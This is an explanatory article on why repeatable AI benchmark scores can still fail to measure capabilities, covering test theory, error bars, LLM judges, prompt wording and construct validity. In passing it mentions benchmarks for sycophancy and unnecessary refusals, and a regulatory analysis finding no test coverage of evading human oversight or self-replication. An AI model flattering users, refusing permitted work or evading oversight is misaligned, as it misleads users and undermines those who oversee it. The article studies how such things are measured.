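# Reliability and validity in AI benchmarks: why a repeatable score can fail to measure a capability

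## What do reliability and validity mean for an AI benchmark?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. An item might be a multiple-choice chemistry question, a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, or a faulty computer program to repair. The grader, which determines whether an answer earns credit, can be an answer key, a set of software tests, a human reader, or a second AI model. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of items on which a model earned credit.

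That number records what happened on those items, but people who quote it usually want to know something broader. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of users who care whether a system can do mathematics, since that general ability determines whether it can file taxes, price insurance or teach children. Going from "72% on these 500 problems" to "good at mathematics" is an inference. Psychologists call the capability or trait being inferred, which nobody can observe directly, a construct.

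Psychometrics, the statistical study of tests, evaluates measurements by their reliability and validity. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines reliability as the extent to which scores are consistent across testing occasions, editions of the test, or raters. For a benchmark, these correspond to reruns, new items written to the same plan, and different graders. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support what someone concludes from a score. Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. Nobody can therefore certify a benchmark as valid once and for all. A score of 72% may be good evidence that a model can solve school algebra problems written in English but poor evidence that it can check a proof.

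### What a "true score" contains

The mathematics of reliability comes from classical test theory, whose origins Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, place in Charles Spearman's 1904 work on how measurement error weakens correlations. It starts from one equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T is the "true score" and E is random error. A model that takes a 500-problem mathematics benchmark five times might score 71, 74, 72, 73 and 70 percent, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The average of these scores is 72. T is the value the average would approach over an endless series of runs. If T is 72, the error was −1 on the first run and +2 on the second. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) uses the same scheme for algorithms compared on a suite of test problems. Each algorithm has a true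 probability of solving a given problem, and an experiment measures that probability plus error.

The word "true" is misleading, because T is an average over repetitions. Lee and Harris note that this definition rules out reading T as what the test's developers meant to assess. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 15 of the 500 problems. A model that solves all 15 correctly loses three percentage points on every run, and averaging doesn't remove the loss because it is part of T. Memorised answers have the opposite effect. If the solutions to 50 of the problems were in a model's training data and it can recite them, it gets credit for them on every run.

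AI researchers sometimes use "reliable" more loosely, to mean "trustworthy". For example, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* lists annotator error and contamination (benchmark items, answers or close variants appearing in a model's training data) among the problems that affect the reliability of benchmarks. In the classical sense, a leaked item or an unchanging mistake in the answer key need not lower reliability.

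T also depends on what the investigator chooses to count as a repetition. If a repetition means running the same 500 problems again, any luck in the selection of those problems is part of T. If it means drawing 500 new problems from the same source, that luck is part of E. Lee and Harris hold that no definition is always right. Generalizability theory, an extension of the classical model, handles several kinds of repetition at once.

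### Reliability as a share of the variance

A reliability coefficient describes a group of test takers, here a set of models, and concerns the differences among their scores. The usual measure of those differences is the variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and have no correlation with true scores. The variance of a sum equals the two separate variances plus twice their covariance, and here the covariance is zero, so

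var(X) = var(T) + var(E)

Reliability is the share of the total that comes from true scores:

reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X)

A reliability of 0.90 means that 90% of the variance in the observed scores comes from differences that would recur, and the other 10% comes from noise.

Nobody can observe T, but two parallel versions of a test make the ratio var(T)/var(X) measurable. Each model then has two scores, X = T + E and X′ = T + E′, whose errors are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The scores share only T, so their covariance is var(T). Dividing this by var(X) gives their correlation, which is the reliability.

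The coefficient depends heavily on which models are tested. Suppose the noise in a percentage score has a variance of 10, a typical error of about three points. If the models differ widely in ability, with a true-score variance of 90, reliability is 0.90. For a handful of near-equal models at the top of a leaderboard, with a true-score variance of 10, the same benchmark has a reliability of 0.50 with the same noise. The classical model has no separate terms for system ability and item difficulty. *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* contrasts this weakness with item response theory, a family of models that estimates both.

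*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that when one language model grades another's answers, the reliability coefficient describes the whole measurement system rather than the judge alone, because either the mix of answers in the bank or the judge's own errors can produce the same figure. A high coefficient therefore does not by itself show that the judge is reliable.

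### Why repeatable error counts towards reliability

The true score can hold several ingredients. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) points out that when more than one hidden variable affects the responses, the true score may depend on all of them and need not purely reflect any one. For a benchmark, a simple way to write this is

X = C + S + E

C is the part of the score that comes from the construct. S is the part that comes from all stable influences unrelated to the construct, such as leaked answers, practice with the multiple-choice format, or a grader's preference for long answers. E is noise, as before. T is now C + S, and the reliability formula does not separate the two.

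Suppose the three parts are uncorrelated and have variances of 20, 70 and 10 across a group of models. The total is 100, and

reliability = (20 + 70) / 100 = 0.90

By the usual standards that is a good figure. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the common range for established psychological instruments. Now take the correlation between the score and the construct. C has no correlation with S or E, so the covariance of X and C is just var(C), which is 20. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

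corr(X, C) = 20 / (√100 × √20) = √0.20 ≈ 0.45

Only a fifth of the variance in the scores reflects the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. The benchmark's makers could reduce noise by running every model many times and averaging the scores, or reduce S by removing leaked items.

| | var(C) | var(S) | var(E) | Reliability | Correlation with the construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 20 | 70 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
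| Noise cut to 1 | 20 | 70 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Irrelevant influence cut to 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Cutting the noise by nine tenths makes the score almost perfectly repeatable but barely improves it as a measure of the construct. Cutting the irrelevant influence improves the measure much more, even though it lowers reliability, because much of the repeatable part of the score was error. Anyone who chose between the second and third versions by reliability would choose the worse measure.

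The example treats C and S as uncorrelated, which they seldom are in practice. A larger model may both reason better and remember more of its training data, and the correlation between score and construct would then be higher than 0.45. Variance also reflects only differences between models. If leaked answers added exactly five points to every model's score, S would have no variance and the reliability and correlation would not change, but every score would be five points too high.

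*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes how a stable influence of this kind can enter tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Many of these tests use a language model to play the customer whom the agent has to serve. Caban cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than the real ones, and the agents' success rates shifted by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The results were also consistently worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. Caban argues that a panel of graders could agree on every score for the simulated conversations without correcting any of these distortions.

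### The square-root limit

Low reliability does restrict what a score can show, and the restriction has an exact form. Let Y be any outside quantity that the benchmark ought to track, such as the share of real bug reports a model fixes after a company has adopted it. Assume that the random error in the benchmark score has no correlation with Y. Then only T contributes to the covariance of X and Y:

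cov(X, Y) = cov(T, Y)

Dividing both sides by the standard deviations of X and Y turns the left side into a correlation. On the right, multiplying and dividing by the standard deviation of T gives

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √(var(T) / var(X)) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability

No correlation can exceed 1, so the correlation between a test and any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. Lin gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40. Its correlation with even a perfectly measured criterion can be no higher than √0.40, or about 0.63, however strong the underlying relationship. If the criterion is also noisy, this limit is multiplied by the square root of the criterion's reliability. A benchmark with a reliability of 0.90 can therefore correlate with a record of workplace performance with a reliability of 0.50 at no more than √0.45, or about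 0.67.

In the classical model, reliability is necessary for validity. A score that is all noise has zero reliability and cannot correlate with anything, including the construct. Lin gives the example of a thermometer whose readings for one healthy person vary between roughly 95°F and 103°F, so it cannot be used to identify who has a fever.

The limit is a ceiling, however, and a score can lie far below it. For the original benchmark in the table the ceiling is √0.90, about 0.95, and the correlation with the construct is 0.45. The gap has a simple source. Putting C in the place of Y gives

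corr(X, C) = √reliability × √(var(C) / var(T))

which here is 0.95 × 0.47. Repeating the test yields an estimate of the first factor and no information about the second. Lin has a thermometer for this case too, a clinical one in boiling water. It returns the same maximum reading every time, and the reading says almost nothing about how hot the water is.

The argument that validity requires reliability concerns correlations across a group of models, so it doesn't apply to every use of a score. If five models all score between 97% and 98%, the differences among them may be mostly noise and the reliability for that group close to zero. The scores could still be sound evidence that each model can solve nearly all problems of that type, but they would be useless for deciding which model is best.

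### Two basic failures, and the evidence that can reveal them

Messick named two major threats to construct validity, which is how well a score reflects the construct it is said to measure. The first is construct-irrelevant variance, the S in the equation above. He called part of it "excess reliable variance". It can make a test too hard for some test takers, as when a test of subject knowledge demands unusual skill in reading. It can also make a test too easy, as in one of his 1995 examples, where some readers already know a reading-comprehension passage well. Training data can create the same problem for AI benchmarks.

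Deciding which influences on a score are irrelevant requires a definition of the construct. Messick observed that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might count as an irrelevant influence on a test of mathematical knowledge, but as part of what a test of the broader "mathematical power" described in American teaching standards should measure. Similarly, when a coding benchmark has vague instructions, whether guessing the author's intention belongs in S (irrelevant influences) or C (the construct) depends on what the benchmark's makers mean by the ability to write software.

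The second threat is construct underrepresentation, a test's failure to cover important parts of the construct. It lowers validity even when S is zero. For example, if mathematical ability consisted of two equally important and uncorrelated skills, calculation and proof, each with a variance of 90, a benchmark that tested only calculation, with a noise variance of 10, would have a reliability of 0.90. Everything stable in the score would be relevant, but its correlation with the whole ability would be only about 0.67. Real skills tend to be correlated, which makes the loss smaller. Still, gaps in coverage can be large. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the list of model capabilities in the European Union's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the regulation, 61.6% went to the tendency to state falsehoods and 31.2% to dependable performance. Evading human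 oversight, self-replication and autonomous AI development had no coverage.

Testers use several kinds of evidence to look for both failures. Content evidence comes from checking whether the items sample the construct's full scope or only the part that is easy to score. Criterion evidence, which supports what psychologists call criterion validity, is a match between scores and an outcome outside the test, at the same time or later. Convergent evidence is agreement with other tests of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with tests of different constructs. If a mathematics benchmark ranks models exactly as a history benchmark does, it probably doesn't measure anything specific to mathematics. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies convergent and discriminant evidence to 56 benchmarks of capability and safety.

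Convergent evidence is stronger when the second benchmark doesn't share the first one's irrelevant influences. If a second benchmark has the same leaked answers and format as the original benchmark in the table, the two share both C and S. Their scores will correlate at 0.90, which is the same as the reliability. A second benchmark of equal quality whose irrelevant influences are unrelated to the first one's would share only C, and the correlation would drop to 20/100, or 0.20.

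## How repeatable are benchmark scores, and what does repetition leave untested?

Testers can repeat a benchmark in several ways, and each exposes a different source of error. In the table below, "judge" means a language model that grades the answers.

| What changes | Error it can expose | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (an identical rerun) | Differences in hardware and software | Items, wording, judge |
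| The model's random choice of words | Luck in one set of answers | Items, wording, judge |
| The items | Luck in which questions the benchmark contains | Style of wording, judge |
| The wording | Dependence on one phrasing | Content of the items, judge |
| The judge | One judge's quirks | Mistakes and preferences common to all the judges |

Rerunning a benchmark under identical conditions can give a different score. A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses its words. At zero it always picks the most likely word, so its answers should never change, but in practice the computing infrastructure makes them vary. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero varied with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

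### Error bars

The usual error bar on a benchmark score deals mainly with luck in the choice of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, p is the proportion right and n is the number of items, the standard error of the score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

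A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a model that scores 80% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so the interval is 80% plus or minus 3.5 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Many reading tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions in 588 such groups. When Miller allowed for the grouping, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the formula works for benchmarks with thousands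 of items but understates the uncertainty for those with fewer than a few hundred.

Some of the error comes from the items and some from the randomness of the answers:

var(score) = (variance between items + average variance within items) / n

Asking each question K times and averaging divides the within-item variance by K but leaves the between-item variance unchanged. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success on an item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which makes the between-item variance 1/12 and the within-item variance 1/6. Asking each question twice then cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds because the between-item variance remains.

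Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness. At temperature zero, a model that was right 60% of the time on a true-or-false item becomes right every time, and one that was right 40% of the time becomes wrong every time. In the example, the within-item variance disappears while the between-item variance triples to 1/4, which equals the original total variance, so the score is stable on reruns but no more precise.

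What an error bar means also depends on whether evaluators repeat the same items or draw new ones. *New Report* (2026), which introduces a guide to evaluation statistics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the particular items tested and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar items. Reruns are enough to estimate benchmark accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error bars, and some of the models NIST tested on graduate-level science questions differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

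Published error bars often cover only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 tasks done by typing commands into a computer, and its leaderboard's intervals reflect only reruns of those tasks. Those intervals distinguish the models in 4 of the 16 pairs ranked next to each other. Messing recalculated the intervals to include luck in the choice of tasks and differences between harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The new intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

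### Comparing two models on the same items

Separate error bars can exaggerate the uncertainty about which of two models is better. Suppose model A gets 400 of 500 items right and model B gets 415, a lead of three percentage points. If the models had been tested on different sets of items, the margin of error on the difference would be 4.8 points, and the lead could easily be luck.

If both models took the same items, the tester can compare them item by item. Suppose both got 390 items right, only B got another 25 right, and only A got another 10 right. They did equally well on the remaining 75, which both got wrong. Per item, the variance of the difference is 35/500 − 0.03², or about 0.069, so the standard error is √(0.069 / 500), about 1.2 points. The margin of error shrinks to 2.3 points, and the lead of three points now exceeds it. The general rule is

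var(A − B) = var(A) + var(B) − 2 cov(A, B)

Models tend to find the same items hard, so the covariance is usually positive and the paired error is smaller.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Either pairing the items or averaging many answers per item lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on various benchmarks and found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired difference than the choice of items does, so averaging is especially useful.

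However, pairing can't remove an unfair advantage. If B leads because its training data included test answers, a paired comparison gives a smaller margin of error around the same misleading lead.

As with the reliability coefficient, how much noise testers can tolerate depends on how far apart the models are. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied developers who train small models on several datasets and use the results to choose a dataset for a large one. They defined signal as the gap between the best and worst scores, and noise as the fluctuation in one model's score over the last stages of training, each divided by the average score. Across benchmarks, neither measure alone correlated much with how often the small models' ranking held for larger ones, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79. This is good evidence that the ratio helps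 developers choose benchmarks for such experiments. But the study tested the larger models on the same benchmarks, so a stable influence on scores that is unrelated to the capability could also improve the prediction.

### Counting several sources of error at once

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that generalizability theory concerns how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others that the researcher considers equally acceptable.

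The researcher first collects scores for many combinations of conditions. For a benchmark with judges, every judge might grade every system's answer to every item several times, where a "system" is a model together with its instructions. The researcher then splits the variance of the scores into parts. One part comes from overall differences between systems, another from differences in how hard the items are, and another from differences in how harshly the judges grade. Other parts come from interactions. For example, a system may do unusually well on certain items, or a judge may favour a particular system's style.

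A harsh judge who takes a point off every system doesn't change their order. A judge who favours one system's style can, so for ranking purposes only variance that involves the system counts as error. Writing V for a variance, s for systems, i for items and j for judges, and averaging over n_i items, n_j judges and n_r repeated runs, the error variance is

V(error) = V(si)/n_i + V(sj)/n_j + V(sij)/(n_i × n_j) + V(e)/(n_i × n_j × n_r)

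where V(e) is the variance between runs. The generalizability coefficient is then

V(s) / (V(s) + V(error))

The generalizability coefficient has the same form as the classical reliability ratio, but with several kinds of error in the denominator. The related dependability coefficient also counts differences in judges' harshness and items' difficulty as error. It suits cases where the level of a score matters, such as when there is a pass mark. Once researchers have estimated the variances, they can use the formula to predict how reliable scores would be with a different number of items or judges.

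The largest source of error differs between benchmarks. Messing applied a similar breakdown to average scores on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judges. Terms involving the judges made up about 73% of the uncertainty in those averages, while wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test scored against an answer key rather than by judges, the questions contributed about 80% and wording 2.7%.

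Collecting more data under one condition can make the reported uncertainty less accurate. Messing simulated this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, using language models as judges in place of the human voters. With one judge and one wording, the usual 95% intervals performed reasonably well at 100 comparisons. At 2,000, they contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the larger sample had narrowed the interval around one judge's opinion.

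### Why one judge sets a ceiling

The simplest check on a judge is to have it grade the same answers repeatedly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports such a test, with 50 rounds of grading on 29 questions. The reliability of a single grade was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, two small OpenAI models. About 45% of the variance in scores came from the judges changing their grades for the same answers. The paper attributes the other 55% to real differences in quality, but that share would also include any consistent preference, such as for long answers.

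In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) varied the judges as well, and analysed 350,000 judgments. The items came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, three public collections of open-ended requests, and from a fourth set of items, which Anand chose because systems' scores on them differed widely. On the public sets, nine judges graded answers from 42 systems on a scale of 0 to 5, grading each answer three times. Overall differences between systems accounted for only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, compared with about 19% on Arena-Hard.

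The most important result follows from the formula for V(error). Suppose there is one judge, so n_j is 1, and let the number of items grow without limit. The terms V(si)/n_i, V(sij)/n_i and V(e)/(n_i × n_r) all shrink to zero. The term V(sj) has no n_i under it and stays the same size. The coefficient therefore approaches

V(s) / (V(s) + V(sj))

and no number of extra items can raise it further. If a judge likes one system's style more than other judges do, grading thousands of that system's answers gives a very precise estimate of that judge's opinion.

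The ceiling depends on which judges are considered acceptable. The full panel of nine included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge accessed through a different provider. Anand treats the six current models as the main panel.

| Item set | Ceiling with six current judges | Ceiling with all nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| Anand's selected items | 0.929 | 0.746 |
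| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 0.706 |
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 |

A ceiling of 0.600 means that judges' disagreements about particular systems produce two thirds as much variance as differences between the systems themselves. At 0.798, they produce about a quarter as much. With 30 items and three rounds of grading, MT-Bench would need five judges from the smaller panel, or 25 from the larger one, to reach the conventional target of 0.8. The exact figures are uncertain. For the six current judges, the interval around the MT-Bench ceiling runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so one judge might be able to reach 0.8. The existence of a ceiling follows from algebra and doesn't depend on these estimates.

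The grading instructions also affect the ceiling. Anand had used the same general instructions for every item set. In a separate comparison with eight judges, switching to MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers raised its ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. (The match with the six-judge figure in the table is a coincidence.) The number of judges needed to reach 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

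Anand also compared the noise with published improvements. With one judge and 30 MT-Bench items, the smallest difference that the test could reliably detect on the 0–5 scale was 0.63 points under the general instructions and 0.56 under MT-Bench's own. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points, and all were smaller than the 0.54 points detectable with the benchmark's full 80 items. Some of these improvements may be real, but that design could not reliably detect them.

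In a smaller experiment, judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Four judges compared each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, in both orders. The ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000, so it imposed almost no limit. Judges who use a rating scale differently can still agree on which answer is better.

They also shared a bias toward the answer that came first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer was first, which is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them. Yet the ceiling was 0.996 when the system's answer always came first and 0.989 when it always came second, so the bias could not be detected from the coefficients for these one-sided designs, only by swapping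 the answers.

Testers also need to confirm that a repetition took place. When Anand first asked the judges to grade the same answers again, an intermediate server returned stored copies of earlier replies in 99.8% of cases. The judges appeared perfectly consistent because they had regraded almost none of the answers. Identification codes attached to the replies revealed the mistake.

### Changing the wording and the set-up

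In most benchmarks, each item has a single wording. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that changes in wording can shift a model's score systematically, so testers should not treat them as random noise. In simplified form, their equation for the score on an item is

score = ability on the item + effect of the wording + random error

Averaging over many items would remove the effect of wording if the wording were as likely to raise a model's score as to lower it. But the same people usually write all the items in a similar style, which may suit one model better than another.

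To measure the effect, they gave seven small open models questions from eight tasks, such as deciding which of two words is longer or which rhymes with a third. They compared each model's accuracy on the original wording with its average over 20 alternative wordings, and drew 20 answers per original question to reduce random error. The two figures differed by up to 15 points, and which was higher depended on the model and task. In a task about cause and effect, the smaller of two Qwen models scored higher than the larger one on the original wording, and the same was true of two Gemma models. Averaging over the alternative wordings reversed both results.

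In Messing's MMLU results, by contrast, average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. This may be partly because stronger models are less sensitive to wording. Jo and Wilson found smaller shifts, of up to about 8 points on one task, in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, although both are now well behind the best models. The result also depends on which wordings are tested. Messing left out a fifth wording, which had no instruction to answer with a letter, because many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the uncertainty from 2.7% to 70%. Testers have to decide which wordings are equivalent before they can measure sensitivity to wording.

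Scoring choices can also change a ranking. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) evaluated six Norwegian language models, each trained on a different collection of text, in two reasonable ways. The set-ups differed in how they presented the multiple-choice questions, whether they counted correct answers or measured the probability a model gave to them, and how they combined tasks. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of −0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. The set-ups ranked 12 of the 15 pairs of models in opposite orders. A developer who reran either set-up could get a stable ranking and still not learn that the other would favour a different collection of text.

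Companies often use models inside a scaffold, a program that organises the model's work, for example by splitting a task among several copies of the model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds change models' scores on safety benchmarks. The study tested six models on four benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 graded responses.

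On average, two of the scaffolds changed the scores by less than one point. The third, which splits a question into parts and merges the answers, lowered them by 7.3 points, partly because it often removed the answer options from the questions. The effects on individual models could be much larger. On the sycophancy items, the third scaffold lowered the safety score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the overall variance, but that figure is a poor guide to how much the third scaffold would affect either model.

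Gringras then calculated a generalizability coefficient for a combined safety score, treating both the benchmarks and the scaffolds as interchangeable conditions, and got 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The estimate came from only five models, because the sixth lacked results on one benchmark. It is also sensitive to small changes in the analysis, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark. The combined score could be useless for ranking models or quite reliable, so these data give no good reason to base a release decision on it. The largest random component was the tendency of models to do well on some benchmarks and badly on others, which may reflect differences in what the four benchmarks measure more than error.

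### Errors that every condition shares

A reliability figure covers only the conditions the tester varied. If the stable irrelevant influence S from the earlier split of a score raises a system's score under every judge, item and wording, it becomes part of V(s) in the generalizability formula.

Length may be one such influence. On the public item sets, Anand found that longer answers tended to get higher grades, and that length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. Longer answers may sometimes deserve better grades. But if the judges all reward length for its own sake, adding judges will make the scores more repeatable without correcting the mistake. On the items Anand selected, which set explicit limits on length and format, the correlation between length and grade was close to zero.

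*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports an experiment that compared an LLM judge's decisions with an answer key. The judge, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten points that each answer might contain. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing but overlooked only 0.1% of those that were there. KR-20, a standard coefficient for how consistently the ten points rank the answers, was 0.5223 for the judge's decisions and 0.5231 for perfectly correct ones, so the judge's leniency barely changed it. By contrast, in simulations with the judge's overall error rate held fixed, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

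Comparing scores with an outside standard can reveal problems that repetition misses. Anand used SummEval, a dataset in which three human experts had rated article summaries from 16 systems. Going from ten articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised the generalizability coefficient, a measure of repeatability, from 0.711 to 0.959. Agreement between the judges' and experts' rankings (Kendall's tau) rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and did not improve over the last four increases in test size. Across all the designs, the judges identified 23% to 32% of the experts' top three systems, compared with about 19% for random picks.

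## What makes a score evidence of a capability, and how often is that shown?

Suppose a model scores 90% on a mathematics test, and its developer concludes that it can reason mathematically. Even if testers still get about 90% when they rerun the test, replace the items and change the grader, the conclusion needs another kind of evidence. Psychologists have disagreed about what kind since the 1950s. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl tied validity to a network of tested relations, Samuel Messick and Michael Kane to an argument for each use of a score, and Denny Borsboom to a real attribute that causes the scores. AI researchers have taken up all three accounts.

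### A network of tested relations

Criterion evidence is enough to validate some tests. An employer, for example, can compare job applicants' test scores with their sales a year later. Reasoning has no equivalent measure to compare scores with. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed construct validation for such cases. Their paper grew out of an American Psychological Association committee that was deciding what test makers should investigate before publishing a test.

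Their solution was the nomological network, which Trochim's *The Nomological Network* translates as "lawful network". It is a theory of how a construct relates to other constructs and to things people can observe. These relations give the construct its meaning, and a test is valid to the extent that its scores behave as the theory predicts.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, works out what this would involve for reasoning in language models. The example borrows its network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general ability factor at the top. Reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a number sequence, completing a syllogism and planning several steps ahead. It should correlate with working memory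 (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) but have little or no correlation with emotional intelligence.

To support the developer's claim, a researcher would draw up a similar network for mathematical reasoning and build a separate benchmark for each task in it. Each benchmark's items should represent its task, and its scores should agree with those of an independently built benchmark of the same task. If the score stands in for a practical skill, such as filling in tax forms, it should also correlate with that skill. The researcher would then test many models and compare the observed correlations with the predicted ones. One model's 90% on one test isn't enough, because the predictions are about correlations across models and tests.

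When the results contradict the network, it can be hard to tell why. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some language models do very well on reasoning tests but badly on working memory tests. Either test may be faulty, or a theory of human abilities may not describe language models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since benchmark makers are only beginning to validate their work. That is sensible for now, but researchers who always blamed the benchmarks could never discover that the theory was wrong.

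### An argument for each use of a score

Messick's view, that validity belongs to what a score means rather than to the test, leads to a different procedure. Kane developed it into what measurement specialists call the argument-based account. The researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions it requires, gathers evidence for and against each one, and then cuts the conclusion back to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express this as a formula:

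M ∧ A → I

M is the measurement, A the set of assumptions and I the inference. The symbol ∧ means "and", so the inference follows only from the measurement and the assumptions together. The table applies their conditions to the mathematics test.

| Conclusion drawn from the 90% | Assumptions it adds |
|---|---|
| The model would score about 90% on new items from the same source | The items are independent of the model, form a random sample and are numerous enough |
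| It would do about as well on other tests of mathematical reasoning | Performance holds up with other kinds of items and other scoring rules |
| It can reason mathematically | The tests cover what the definition of mathematical reasoning includes, and the scoring reflects it |
| It is good enough to check an engineer's calculations | The scoring reflects the cost of each kind of mistake, and the test resembles the job |

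The developer's claim is in the third row. To defend it, the developer would have to decide whether a correct answer reached through invalid steps counts as reasoning. If it doesn't, and the grader checks only final answers, the scoring assumption has little support. The developer should then make a weaker claim, such as "the model usually finds the right answer to problems of this kind".

Messick also counted the consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Borsboom and others object that this makes the concept so broad that nobody can tell where validity has been established. Freiesleben objects instead that the argument-based account offers little help in defining reasoning. The third row of the table depends on such a definition.

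### A cause inside the model

Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a much shorter definition in 2004. A test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. For the mathematics test to meet this definition, mathematical reasoning would have to exist in the models, and having more of it would have to cause higher scores.

Correlations between tests can't establish that a score measures reasoning. Borsboom wrote that they "are not enough, no matter what their size". Researchers would probably have to look inside the models, find the mechanism responsible for reasoning, and show that weakening it lowers the score. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, has identified mechanisms for some narrow behaviours, such as adding two numbers. Freiesleben considers the evidence for anything as broad as reasoning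 too fragmentary.

Under the causal account, if some models score higher only because they memorised more of the leaked answers, the test is measuring memorisation, whatever its scores correlate with. The account also implies that no benchmark can measure a language model's reasoning if nothing inside the model corresponds to reasoning. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" can help people describe and predict what models do without assuming anything about what is inside them.

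### Which account suits language models?

Freiesleben argues for the network account as a middle way. It doesn't require researchers to prove that a capability exists inside a model, and unlike the argument-based account, it defines the capability. It may also be easier to apply to models than to people, because psychologists struggle to give the same participants dozens of tests, whereas researchers can easily run a model on another benchmark. Starting from a theory of human abilities also keeps the meaning of "reasoning" close to what most readers expect.

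Psychology's record suggests that inexpensive testing won't be enough to establish a benchmark's validity. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Benchmark makers would still have to agree on a theory that makes testable predictions.

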